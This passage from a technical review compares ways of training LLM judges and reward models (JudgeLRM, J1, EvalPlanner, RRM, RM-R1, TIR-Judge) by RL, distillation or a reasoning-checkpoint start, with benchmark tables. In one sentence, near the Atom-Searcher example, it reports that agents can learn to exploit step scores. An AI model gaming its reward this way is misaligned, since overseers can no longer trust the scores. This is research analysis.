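- **Order:** 2 points if the scores rank the answers as GPT-4 did, and −1.5 otherwise.
- **Closeness:** 1 point if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the scores are off by at most 2 in total.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's.

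Suppose GPT-4 scored two answers 4 and 8. A judge that scores them 3 and 9 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that scores them 8 and 4 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The team tested its judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 response pairs for which people picked a winner or called a tie. About 10% are ties. The F1 score appears to give wins, losses and ties equal weight, while agreement is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human ones.

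| Model | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 63.96 | 59.81 |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning | 73.57 | 67.98 |
| JudgeLRM-7B without the closeness and confidence rewards | 75.78 | 70.36 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28 | 75.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.67 | 72.48 |

JudgeLRM-7B beats the supervised model by 7 F1 points. It also beats DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, but only because the test includes ties. R1 agrees with the human labels slightly more often, and without ties the two models' F1 scores are 83.47 and 83.38. Matching R1 is still a strong result for a 7B model that had no judging traces to learn from.

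The closeness and confidence rewards weaken the claim that a right-or-wrong verdict is a sufficient signal. These rewards, which depend on GPT-4's exact scores, account for about two-thirds of JudgeLRM's lead over the supervised model. But most of their benefit comes from ties, and when ties are excluded, removing them lowers F1 by only 1 point. A binary signal therefore seems nearly sufficient for teaching a judge to pick the better answer, but less useful for teaching it to recognize when two answers are equally good.

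The supervised model is a weak baseline. It was trained on the same JudgeLM data, in which GPT-4's reference judgments give the two scores first and a short explanation after. A model that copies this format scores the answers before it writes any reasoning, so the reasoning can't affect the scores. On one test question, a request for study notes on the history of the United States, the first answer repeated a few vague sentences and the second listed fourteen dated events. The supervised model began with "5,5" and then criticized the repetition. JudgeLRM-7B discussed each answer, flagged the first for dating the country's founding to 1775, and gave scores of 2 and 9. The human annotators also chose the second answer.

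JudgeLRM is therefore good evidence for reasoning before the verdict, but it provides little evidence about distillation like RM-R1's, in which the student copies reasoning that precedes the verdict. The 7-point gap combines the effect of RL with the effect of reasoning first, and the paper's breakdown by category suggests that the second effect matters a lot. JudgeLRM has no lead over the supervised model on questions about office software, where 7% of cases require reasoning to judge. It leads by 4.5 points on entertainment and media, where 29% do. The other three categories fall in between on both measures, although five categories are weak evidence of a trend.

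JudgeLRM also transfers badly. Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, measured it at 75.2 on RewardBench, 64.7 on RM-Bench and 53.1 on RMB, an average of 64.3. Their own 7B judge, which started from a Qwen2.5 instruction checkpoint and had a distilled warm start, averaged 73.9. The two judges trained on very different pairs, so the warm start can't explain the whole gap. Formatting may also explain some of it. When Xu and colleagues ran JudgeLRM-7B on three harder reasoning benchmarks, it averaged 25.7%, well below the untrained Qwen model's 35.9%, and they noted systematic problems with its output format. A 7B version of RM-R1 had the same formatting problems.

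### J1 and its synthetic pairs

JudgeLRM did not use a teacher's reasoning traces, but it still took its labels from GPT-4. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, removed that dependence by building pairs of answers in which the better one is known in advance. For about 17,000 requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, a language model wrote an altered version of each request and answered it, and that answer served as the worse one for the original request. For another 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset, the worse answer was one with a wrong final result. The WildChat labels depend on the assumption that an answer to a slightly different question is worse, which will usually hold.

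J1 applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with five judgments per prompt. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders within the same batch, to discourage the judge from favoring whichever answer came first. The basic reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter version gave the reward only if the judge was right in both orders. With the stricter version, the share of PPE correctness pairs that the 8B judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell from 59.2% to 58.4%. J1's main 8B results match those of the version with the basic reward.

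Formatting was not an obstacle for J1. Adding a reward for correct format left the 8B judge's RewardBench score almost unchanged and slightly lowered its scores on most other tests. J1's format is only some reasoning followed by a verdict, which is much simpler than Xiaohongshu's three scored steps, so an instruction-tuned checkpoint can probably manage it from the start. The KL penalty, which keeps the model near that checkpoint, may even have helped the 8B judge. Without it, the judge's RM-Bench score fell from 73.4 to 69.8, though its JudgeBench score rose by about a point. The team dropped the penalty for the 70B judge to encourage exploration.

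The natural comparison is EvalPlanner, an earlier Meta judge trained on the same pairs. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had the model write an evaluation plan from the user's request alone, carry out the plan on both answers, and give a verdict. They fine-tuned the model on its own traces that reached the right verdict, then ran two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor good traces over bad ones from a set collected in advance. GRPO instead keeps sampling new traces as the judge changes. Neither judge had a teacher, so this comparison is between RL and self-training and doesn't cover distillation.

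| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 83.0 | 68.1 | 53.0 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | 85.4 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | 70.2 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 60.0 |

At 8B, J1 clearly outperforms EvalPlanner. EvalPlanner scores 30.2% under JudgeBench's two-order rule, not far above the 25% expected from guessing independently each time. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders is 50.5%, about the same as guessing, compared with about 57% for J1.

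At 70B, the two judges are much closer. EvalPlanner leads by half a point on RewardBench, even though J1's team used that benchmark to choose its checkpoint, which should have favored J1. J1 leads by 3.4 points on JudgeBench, but that is a difference of 12 pairs out of 350. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE correctness is more reliable because that test has 12,700 pairs.

J1 also offers some support for the argument that a teacher's ability limits what its student can learn. The 70B judge scores 93.3 on RewardBench, higher than two plausible teachers, GPT-4o (86.7) and DeepSeek-R1 (90.6). Its lead over R1 comes from hard chat questions, where it scores 90.1 to R1's 83.6, and from safety, where it scores 91.9 to 86.4. A student that copied R1 faithfully would have learned from a weaker judge in those areas. R1 is still better at judging mathematics and code, and it leads by 9 points on JudgeBench,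 so a student could still learn from it.

### Reasoning habits without traces to copy

The RM-R1 team mainly worries that weaker models trained only with RL will never find good criteria. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1, trained with RL alone, learned to set out criteria, write a reference answer to compare against, and recheck whether each response was correct. Its traces settled at around 500 tokens, while Think-RM's distilled judge wrote thousands, so J1 needs much less compute to judge the many answers that a policy produces in training.

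J1 didn't discover all of these habits, however. Its training prompt includes instructions to write evaluation criteria, a detailed comparison and, when helpful, a reference answer. Of the main habits in the paper, only the rechecking goes beyond these instructions. RL probably made the judge better at following a procedure that the prompt had already described. This is just as useful to a developer as discovery, since writing a prompt takes far less work than collecting a teacher's traces. The prompt's exact wording seems to matter little. A prompt with instructions to write a plan and then carry it out gave scores within about 2.5 points of the original's on every benchmark, higher on some and lower on others.

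The version of *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published at the International Conference on Learning Representations includes a shorter prompt with an instruction to reason but no mention of criteria or reference answers. Whitehouse and colleagues still list producing criteria and reference answers among J1's behaviours, along with correcting its first assessment and suggesting improvements to poor answers. This would be better evidence that the judges discovered these behaviours in training if they had all started as ordinary instruction-tuned models, but some in this version were built on Qwen3-32B, which had already learned to reason at length.

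JudgeLRM's prompt is less specific than J1's first prompt. It calls for step-by-step reasoning and lists four criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail) but doesn't describe a procedure. JudgeLRM reports that responses grew longer during training and that the judge began to verify facts and double-check itself, as it did with the founding date. The RL-only judge in RM-R1's sickle-cell example left accuracy out of its rubric, whereas JudgeLRM's RL-only judge, which was prompted to consider accuracy, caught a factual error. A line about accuracy in the prompt might have fixed the RM-R1 judge's rubric without distillation.

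Rewarding length alone didn't help JudgeLRM. A small bonus for reasoning of more than 120 tokens left agreement with the human labels unchanged and lowered F1 from 75.05 to 71.34.

### RL and distillation on the same pairs

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce made the most direct comparison between RL and learning from a teacher. They built about 10,000 answer pairs from logic and mathematics questions and used them to train CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, in several ways. The supervised version learned to copy judgments by Llama-3.1-70B, and the DPO version learned from good and bad judgments by the same teacher. The RL version used their own variant of GRPO, which samples 16 judgments for each order of the answers and compares all 32 with one another, so that the judge learns to treat the two orders as the same question.

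| Training | JudgeBench | Same choice in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 |
| Supervised, on the teacher's judgments | 42.9 | 62.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO, on the teacher's judgments | 46.6 | 68.3 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 |
| GRPO with both orders compared | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 |

Supervised training on the teacher's judgments made the judge worse on both JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench, the team's own set of 1,483 hard pairs. DPO lowered its JudgeBench score but raised its ReasoningJudgeBench score by about a point, and both forms of RL improved both scores. The team attributes the losses to the limit set by the teacher's ability and to the mismatch between the teacher's text and what the student would write itself.

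The teacher was a poor choice for this task, though. The newer Llama-3.3-70B scores 48.6 on JudgeBench in J1's tests, about the same as CompassJudger-7B before it was trained in this experiment. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the student was probably learning from a model no better than itself. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a strong reasoning model such as o3 could teach. The experiment also compares distillation with RL, whereas RM-R1 uses distillation to prepare the model for RL.

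Another result in the same paper favors a warm start. In a true RL-only run, Xu and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its average over three reasoning benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 46.0%. The version that began from CompassJudger rose from 43.6% to 50.4%. CompassJudger had already had supervised training on judging, and the paper lists it among judges that learned from a teacher. RL shrank the gap between the two models from almost 8 points to just over 4. In RM-R1's ablation, distillation's advantage also shrank after RL. The two 7B models may differ in more than judge training, so the 4 points are only a rough estimate of that training's benefit.

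After RL on these reasoning pairs, the CompassJudger version, which had the stronger starting model, lost about 5 points on a test of helpfulness and safety, while the Qwen version gained 4.

A fair test would train two judges from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, using the same preference pairs and the same RL, but give only one a distilled warm start. Such tests are rare. TIR-Judge-Zero has a distilled counterpart, but the Zero model alternates RL with fine-tuning on its own filtered outputs, so it isn't trained with RL alone.

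Results on other reasoning tasks are mixed. In *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), fine-tuning a video question-answering model on reasoning traces before RL left it 3 to 7 points worse on three benchmarks than RL alone, which the paper attributes to low-quality traces. In *InftyThink+* (2026), which trains models to follow an unusual reasoning structure on mathematics problems, RL without a supervised stage improved accuracy for the first half of training and then collapsed. Both results are consistent with those for judges. Poor traces hurt CompassJudger, and Xiaohongshu's judge needed a supervised stage to learn its unusual procedure.

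### J1 against R1-distilled Llama

Whitehouse and colleagues also claim a "head-to-head" win over distillation. They compared J1 at 8B and 70B with Llama models of the same sizes that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its 800,000 samples from R1. At 70B, J1 scored 60.0 on JudgeBench against 46.0 for the distilled model, and 93.3 on RewardBench against 86.9. At 8B, J1 scored 85.7 on RewardBench against 73.7. J1's lead at 70B was 1.9 points on RM-Bench and only 0.2 on the human votes in PPE, although the researchers say it wins by large margins on every benchmark.

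The comparison shows that training a model to judge works better than training it in general reasoning. J1 was rewarded for correct verdicts on 22,000 pairs, while DeepSeek's distilled models never received such a reward. The distilled models also had no warm start on traces of good judging, so their scores can't show whether one would have improved J1.

The later Qwen3-32B judge comes closer to a fair comparison, because Whitehouse and colleagues applied J1's kind of RL to a model that already reasoned well. They trained it both to compare pairs and to score single answers. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 80.8, but its JudgeBench score rose only from 70.8 to 71.4. J1's 70B Llama judge gained far more, from 64.3 to 75.0 on average and from 48.6 to 60.0 on JudgeBench. Even after RL, though, the Llama judge scored lower on both measures than Qwen3-32B had before any training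 as a judge.

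## The case for starting from a model that already reasons

Before any training as a judge, Qwen3-32B judged better than J1's larger Llama model, which suggests that much of the skill of judging is general reasoning. A developer who believes this can apply RL on preference pairs directly to a reasoning checkpoint. The developer doesn't need to collect judging traces, and another company has already paid for the reasoning training.

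The argument is clearest for questions with a right answer. Suppose a judge solves a problem correctly with probability s and then picks the answer that agrees with its solution. When it fails to solve the problem, it guesses. Its accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong answer is then:

$$s + \frac{1 - s}{2}$$

A judge that solves 60% of problems and guesses on the rest gets 80% of the pairs right. If more training in mathematics raises the share it solves to 84%, its accuracy rises to 92%, although it has learned nothing specific to judging. These estimates are a little optimistic, because a judge that makes a common mistake may prefer an answer containing the same mistake. The calculation doesn't apply to requests like one for a condolence letter, where there is nothing to solve. The main dispute is whether reasoning training helps with such requests.

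### Reward Reasoning Model

A team separate from DeepSeek's built its judges entirely on this idea. Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Models*, applied GRPO to Qwen models that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. They call the resulting judges RRMs. The preprint, *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), lists about 420,000 preference pairs from four sources:

- 80,000 from Skywork-Reward, the collection that RM-R1 also used
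- 80,000 from Tülu 3, an open post-training dataset
- 80,000 new pairs, in which a small R1-distilled model answered Tülu 3 prompts twice and GPT-4o picked the better answer
- 180,000 pairs built from questions with checkable answers, each with one correct and one incorrect response

Skywork supplied five of every eight training pairs for the 32B judge and five of every seven for the 7B judge, which wasn't trained on the checkable questions. The total of 80,000 Skywork pairs suggests that the team kept the source that Chen and colleagues removed from Skywork because of its telltale formatting token. If so, nearly a fifth of the 32B judge's training pairs contained a shortcut.

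The reward is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, as in RM-R1, but the judge writes 16 judgments per pair, compared with seven in RM-R1. Larger groups help when the model starts out strong, because fewer of them are unanimous. If a judge is right 95% of the time on a pair, all the verdicts are correct in about 70% of groups of seven and 44% of groups of 16.

The prompt lists general criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, and warns against favoring an answer for its position or length. It doesn't require a rubric or a worked solution. It instructs the model to output only its verdict, so the reasoning happens in the thinking stage that R1-distilled models go through before they answer.

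To measure the value of that reasoning, the team used the same checkpoints and data to train a second set of judges, called DirectJudge, which give a verdict immediately. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 |
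| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 |

Reasoning raises the average score by 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B. The entire gain comes from the mathematics and code in the Reasoning section. Across the other three sections, the judges that don't reason score higher on average, by 0.8 points at 7B and 1.4 at 32B. Both kinds of judge began from a reasoning checkpoint, so this comparison doesn't test the starting point, but it does indicate where such a checkpoint's reasoning is useful.

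RRM's results on exam questions fit the same pattern. Guo and colleagues had each judge choose one of 32 candidate answers per question. RRM compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. On MATH, RRM-7B's choice was correct 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o. Its lead was only about 4 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and 3 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o used a different prompt, but that is unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger in mathematics.

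When the judges instead compared pairs of answers from these three tests, RRM-32B averaged 80.7% with a single judgment per pair, while J1's 70B judge averaged 78.2% with a majority vote over 32 judgments. That is a strong result for a model less than half the size. Most of the difference again comes from MATH, where RRM-32B scored 94.3% and J1's judge scored 88.1%.

Guo and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their starting checkpoints before RL, or the result of the same RL applied to an instruction checkpoint. Their experiments therefore show that the recipe works, but not how much of the result comes from the starting point. They did count how many of the 32B model's traces contained certain keywords before and after RL. The share with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" rose from 53% to 63%, and the share with phrases such as "alternatively" rose from 34% to 41%. The share with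 phrases about breaking the problem down fell from 17% to 8%. Keyword counts are a crude measure, but these fit the idea that RL mostly strengthens habits the starting checkpoint already has.

RRM-7B's training was also stable. The model improved steadily in every section of RewardBench, with no sign of overfitting. In contrast, the reward of RM-R1's 14B RL-only judge fell sharply near the end of training. Starting from a reasoning checkpoint may therefore provide the same stability as a distilled warm start, although the two runs differ in too many ways to be sure.

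### RM-R1's two families

Chen and colleagues come closer to comparing starting points. Besides the judges they distilled from Claude and o3, they trained a second set by applying RL directly to R1-distilled Qwen models of the same sizes.

| Size | Starting checkpoint | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Instruction | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
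| 14B | Instruction | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| 14B | Reasoning | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B | Instruction | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 32B | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

Starting from an instruction-tuned model works much better at 7B, while starting from a reasoning model works better at 14B. At 32B the averages are nearly equal, but the reasoning start scores 4.8 points higher on RM-Bench and 3.2 points lower on RMB.

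| Size | Starting checkpoint | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Instruction | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| 14B | Instruction | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 |
| 14B | Reasoning | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 |
| 32B | Instruction | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| 32B | Reasoning | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

In mathematics, the reasoning start adds 12 to 17 points, and the 7B reasoning-start judge scores higher than the 32B instruction-start judge. Under the simple formula above, the gain at 32B corresponds to solving 84% of the problems instead of 60%. In code, the reasoning start adds 7 to 9 points at the two larger sizes but almost nothing at 7B. In chat, it scores slightly lower at every size. With only 129 chat prompts, the 1.1-point gap at 32B means little by itself, but there is no sign of a benefit.

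The reasoning-start judges also seem harder to mislead with style. In RM-Bench's easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more attractive style, while in its hard comparisons the wrong answer does. From easy to hard, the 7B instruction-start judge's accuracy falls by 19.5 points and the reasoning-start judge's by 7.8. At 32B, the drops are 15.9 and 12.8 points. The reasoning-start judges' advantage in mathematics may explain this, since a judge that has worked out the answer needs to rely less on style.

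The reasoning-start judge trails on RMB mostly in harmlessness. At 32B, it scores 6.4 points lower than the instruction-start judge on best-of-N lists that test harmlessness and 3.8 lower on harmlessness pairs, but less than 2 points lower on the helpfulness tests. The same judge scores 1.5 points higher on RM-Bench's safety questions, so the RMB results don't establish that training on mathematics makes a judge worse at safety in general. Part of the explanation may be that the instruction-start family's teachers classify harmlessness similarly to GPT-4, which labeled RMB.

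The claim that reasoning models make better judges therefore holds for mathematics at all three sizes, and for code at 14B and above. These results don't support it for ordinary conversation, and the evidence on safety is mixed.

### Other differences between the families

Chen and colleagues changed several things besides the starting checkpoint, most obviously the amount of imitation. The reasoning checkpoints had already been trained on 800,000 samples from R1, whereas the instruction-start family was trained on 8,700 judging traces. They call their instruction-start judges data-efficient for this reason, which is right if the aim is to get the most from each trace. But a developer can download DeepSeek's checkpoints for free and would have to pay for new traces from Claude and o3, so starting from the more heavily distilled checkpoints may be cheaper.

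The prompts differ too. The instruction-start judges use RM-R1's full chain-of-rubrics prompt, while the reasoning-start judges get only a short request to evaluate the two answers impartially. The shorter prompt could hurt the reasoning-start judges' performance on chat questions, where rubrics are supposed to help most.

The other differences look minor. The judges that started from reasoning models used all the pairs for RL, including those the other family used for distillation. The RL learning rates also differed at 14B and 32B.

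RM-R1's ablation allows a cleaner comparison at 32B, although only on RewardBench. The RL-only judge averaged 89.5 with a plain prompt much like the one used for the reasoning checkpoints, and the judge that started from a reasoning model averaged 90.9. The latter scored 2.8 points higher on Chat, 2.4 higher on Reasoning and 1.4 higher on Safety, but 1.2 lower on Chat Hard. With the full prompt, the RL-only judge averaged 90.8, which almost eliminated the difference.

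On RewardBench, a better prompt improved the instruction checkpoint about as much as 800,000 reasoning samples improved its counterpart. But RewardBench is poorly suited to measuring the difference, because the instruction-start judges already score around 95% on its mathematics and code. The rubric prompt might also improve the reasoning-start judge, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Much of the 11-point deficit on RMB at 7B probably comes from the starting checkpoint, since the deficit is less than a point at 14B. DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, but built its 14B and 32B models on general-purpose Qwen2.5 models.

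RRM-7B supports this explanation. It started from the same checkpoint but used different data and prompts, and it scored 82.2 on RewardBench, 3 points below RM-R1's instruction-start judge of the same size. A majority vote over 16 judgments raised its score only to 84.8. Two teams therefore got disappointing general judges from this checkpoint, so the specifics of RM-R1's RL are an unlikely cause. The 7B results suggest that a model specialized in mathematics is a risky base for a general judge. They don't show that reasoning training is bad for small judges in general.

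### Reasoning models with no training as judges

If reasoning ability carries over to judging, the effect should be visible before any RL on preference pairs. Whitehouse and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama models and Llama models distilled from R1, none of them trained as judges. Their results include scores on FollowBenchEval, which uses 205 pairs to test whether a judge notices when an answer breaks one of the user's constraints, such as a word limit.

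| Benchmark | 8B Instruct | 8B R1-distilled | 70B Instruct | 70B R1-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 80.8 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| PPE correctness | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
| PPE human votes | 56.4 | 59.4 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | 48.6 | 46.0 |

On RM-Bench, the 8B model gains 15 points and the 70B model gains 11. The distilled 8B model also gains almost 11 points on FollowBenchEval, so the benefit isn't confined to mathematics. Checking whether an answer stays under fifteen words takes several careful steps, much like checking a calculation. But the 70B model hardly improves on the human votes in PPE, which reflect taste as well as correctness.

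On JudgeBench, the distilled models surprisingly score slightly lower than the ordinary ones, by about 6 pairs at 8B and 9 at 70B. Its hard problems are where a reasoning model should do best, so the lack of any gain is harder to explain than these small losses.

The length limit may be one cause. Whitehouse and colleagues report capping outputs at 4,096 tokens in their own evaluations. If they applied the same cap to the distilled models, long traces on the hardest problems would sometimes have been cut off before the verdict. This would lower JudgeBench scores especially, because a missing verdict in either order fails the whole pair. Alternatively, these distilled models may not be strong enough for problems this hard. Strong reasoning models do well on JudgeBench, with R1 scoring 68.9 and OpenAI's o1-mini 64.2, both far above the 70B instruction model.

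Newer reasoning models can also be uneven judges. *J1 Poster ICLR2026* (2026), a poster from the J1 team, breaks down PPE's correctness scores for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, neither of which was trained as a judge.

| Source of the questions | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 85.2 | 73.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 75.6 | 72.1 |
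| IFEval (instruction following) | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| MBPP-Plus (code) | 55.9 | 59.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6 | 61.2 |
| Overall | 66.5 | 65.7 |

Qwen3-32B leads by 12 points on mathematics but trails by almost 8 on graduate-level science, so overall it is less than a point ahead. The science result is odd because Qwen3-32B answers such questions better than the Llama model does. Either the ability to answer a question doesn't guarantee the ability to judge other answers to it, or the length limit interfered here as well. A developer who expects reasoning ability to carry over to judging should test this on the subjects the judge will cover.

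Some developers already use such models without further training. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes one example, Atom-Searcher, which uses Qwen3-30B-A3B to score an AI agent's individual steps. The paper criticizes this kind of step score because agents can learn to exploit it and because a number contains no explanation of what went wrong.

### Distillation further upstream

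The RRM preprint describes its method as not "requiring explicit reasoning traces as training data", which is true only of the judging stage. Another company had already distilled the starting checkpoints from R1. They belong to a family that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes as ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

A judge built on R1's general samples has less opportunity to copy a teacher's criteria and verdicts than one trained on judging traces. It could still pick up R1's factual errors, its way of checking work, and its standards for a good answer. This influence is harder to inspect, because developers can read and filter 8,700 judging traces they have collected but usually can't see the training data behind a checkpoint they download.

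The same issue affects judges that begin from apparently ordinary models. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026), a paper on training models to reason in a structured format, describes Qwen3-8B as a distilled model. It reports that Qwen3-8B scores 57.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 29.8 for the base model from which Alibaba made it, which gives an idea of how much a developer inherits by starting there. Distillation may not account for the entire difference, but anyone who applies RL to Qwen3-8B and calls the result teacher-free is leaving out a large part of its training.

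Qwen3 also blurs the distinction between instruction and reasoning checkpoints, because users can switch its thinking mode on or off within one set of weights. When a paper reports RL-only training on a recent model, readers can safely conclude only that the model wasn't trained on judging traces just before RL. Models vary in how much they learned from other models' reasoning before that. Older starting points, such as J1's Llama models and RM-R1's Qwen2.5 models, are more useful for isolating the effect of a teacher, although a developer building a judge today would have better models to choose from.

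### Newer judges and the cost of long reasoning

The 2026 version of J1 is the main example of a judge built on a newer reasoning model. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their Qwen-based 32B judge beats o1-mini, o3 and the full-size R1 on some benchmarks, after training on synthetic pairs alone. Most of its ability came from the checkpoint, since RL raised its average across five benchmarks by only 3.5 points. Small gains like this are to be expected if reasoning checkpoints keep improving, because the judge will get more pairs right from the start and fewer groups of judgments will contain the disagreement that GRPO needs.

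However, instruction checkpoints remain competitive on everyday requests. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes judges built on Qwen instruction models at 7B, 14B and 32B. They score 67.7, 70.6 and 74.3 on RMB, while RM-R1's reasoning-start judges score 55.1, 68.5 and 69.8. The training methods differ, so the starting checkpoint may not explain the whole gap. But RM-R1's instruction-start judges also beat its reasoning-start judges on RMB at every size.

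Judges that start from a reasoning model also need more computing power to run. Chen and colleagues trained R1-distilled 14B judges with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and accuracy improved as the limit rose. Guo and colleagues found the same for RRM at 7B, 14B and 32B when they limited how long the finished judges could think. A judge that makes full use of a reasoning checkpoint may need several times as much computing power as J1's Llama judges, which produce 500-token traces.

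*Reason Only When Needed* addresses this problem by using the model's internal uncertainty to decide when to reason. RRM's comparison with DirectJudge suggests that a judge could skip much of its reasoning this way. Long reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions, but on the hard chat questions the 32B judge was 4 points more accurate when it gave its verdict immediately.

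## The case for a warm start on the judge's own outputs

A developer can also give a judge a warm start without a teacher, by fine-tuning it on its own correct traces before RL or between rounds of it. Supporters of this middle position accept that a supervised stage can make the format consistent and reduce rambling, but they doubt that the traces need to come from a stronger model. A judge that trains on its own text can't pick up a teacher's mistakes, and the developer avoids paying for a teacher or sending private data to another company.

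As with RL alone, the judge can't learn a way of judging that it never tries. Keeping only traces with the right answer also removes less bad reasoning for judges than for models that solve problems. A faulty solution to a mathematics problem rarely ends in the right number by luck, so checking the answer removes most of the bad reasoning. But if a judge guesses four times on a pair, at least one verdict will be right 94% of the time, so the pair nearly always adds to the training data a trace whose reasoning had nothing to do with the answer.

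### A judge that runs code

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test. In it, Xu, Chen and colleagues at Google and Emory University trained two versions of TIR-Judge, a judge that can run Python. The judge reasons, writes a short program, reads the output and continues reasoning, using at most three programs before its verdict.

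In one test, a user asked for a letter to a friend, all in capitals, with at least 40 Os. The trained 8B judge wrote a program to check both answers. The program found 58 and 60 Os, but only the first answer was entirely in capitals, so the judge chose that one. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without a program, arrived at 23 and 20, and picked the second answer because it supposedly had more Os.

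Without training, access to code barely changed Qwen3-8B's score on PPE correctness, from 65.5 to 65.7, and lowered its score on IFBench, a test of whether a judge can tell which answer follows the user's instructions, from 61.3 to 52.5. Running code is therefore an unusual procedure for this checkpoint, like the three scored steps that Xiaohongshu's judge had to learn from a teacher.

Both versions start from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-4B-Instruct with thinking mode off. They use the same roughly 26,000 examples and a variant of GRPO that skips unanimous groups. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict if the format is correct and the code runs without errors, and 0.1 for any other right verdict. On safety and general helpfulness questions, the judge gets the full reward only if it runs no code.

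Unlike the Zero version, which has no teacher, the Distill version uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the training examples with code. The team keeps about 10,000 traces that reach the right verdict, trains the student on them once, and then applies RL.

1. The team applies RL directly to the starting checkpoint.
2. The resulting judge writes four traces for each prompt. The team discards those with a wrong verdict, bad format or failing code, and keeps one per prompt, preferring the shortest or the one that ran the fewest programs.
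3. The original checkpoint, not the RL-trained one, trains on these traces.
4. The team applies RL again, picks the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data, and returns to step 2.

The results cover two such cycles. Step 3 fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on what RL has already found, much as DeepSeek used R1-Zero's edited solutions to start training R1.

### What the two versions scored

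The table shows the judges' accuracy when they compare two answers and can run code. The JudgeBench scores come from judging each pair of answers in only one order, so they aren't comparable with J1's stricter scores on that benchmark.

| Judge | PPE correctness | IFBench | CodeJudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 60.8 | 59.2 | 29.2 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 63.0 |
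| Distill 4B | 71.3 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 87.7 | 78.0 | 70.5 |
| Zero 4B | 76.3 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 65.7 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| Distill 8B | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 87.9 | 82.2 | 72.6 |
| Zero 8B | 75.7 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
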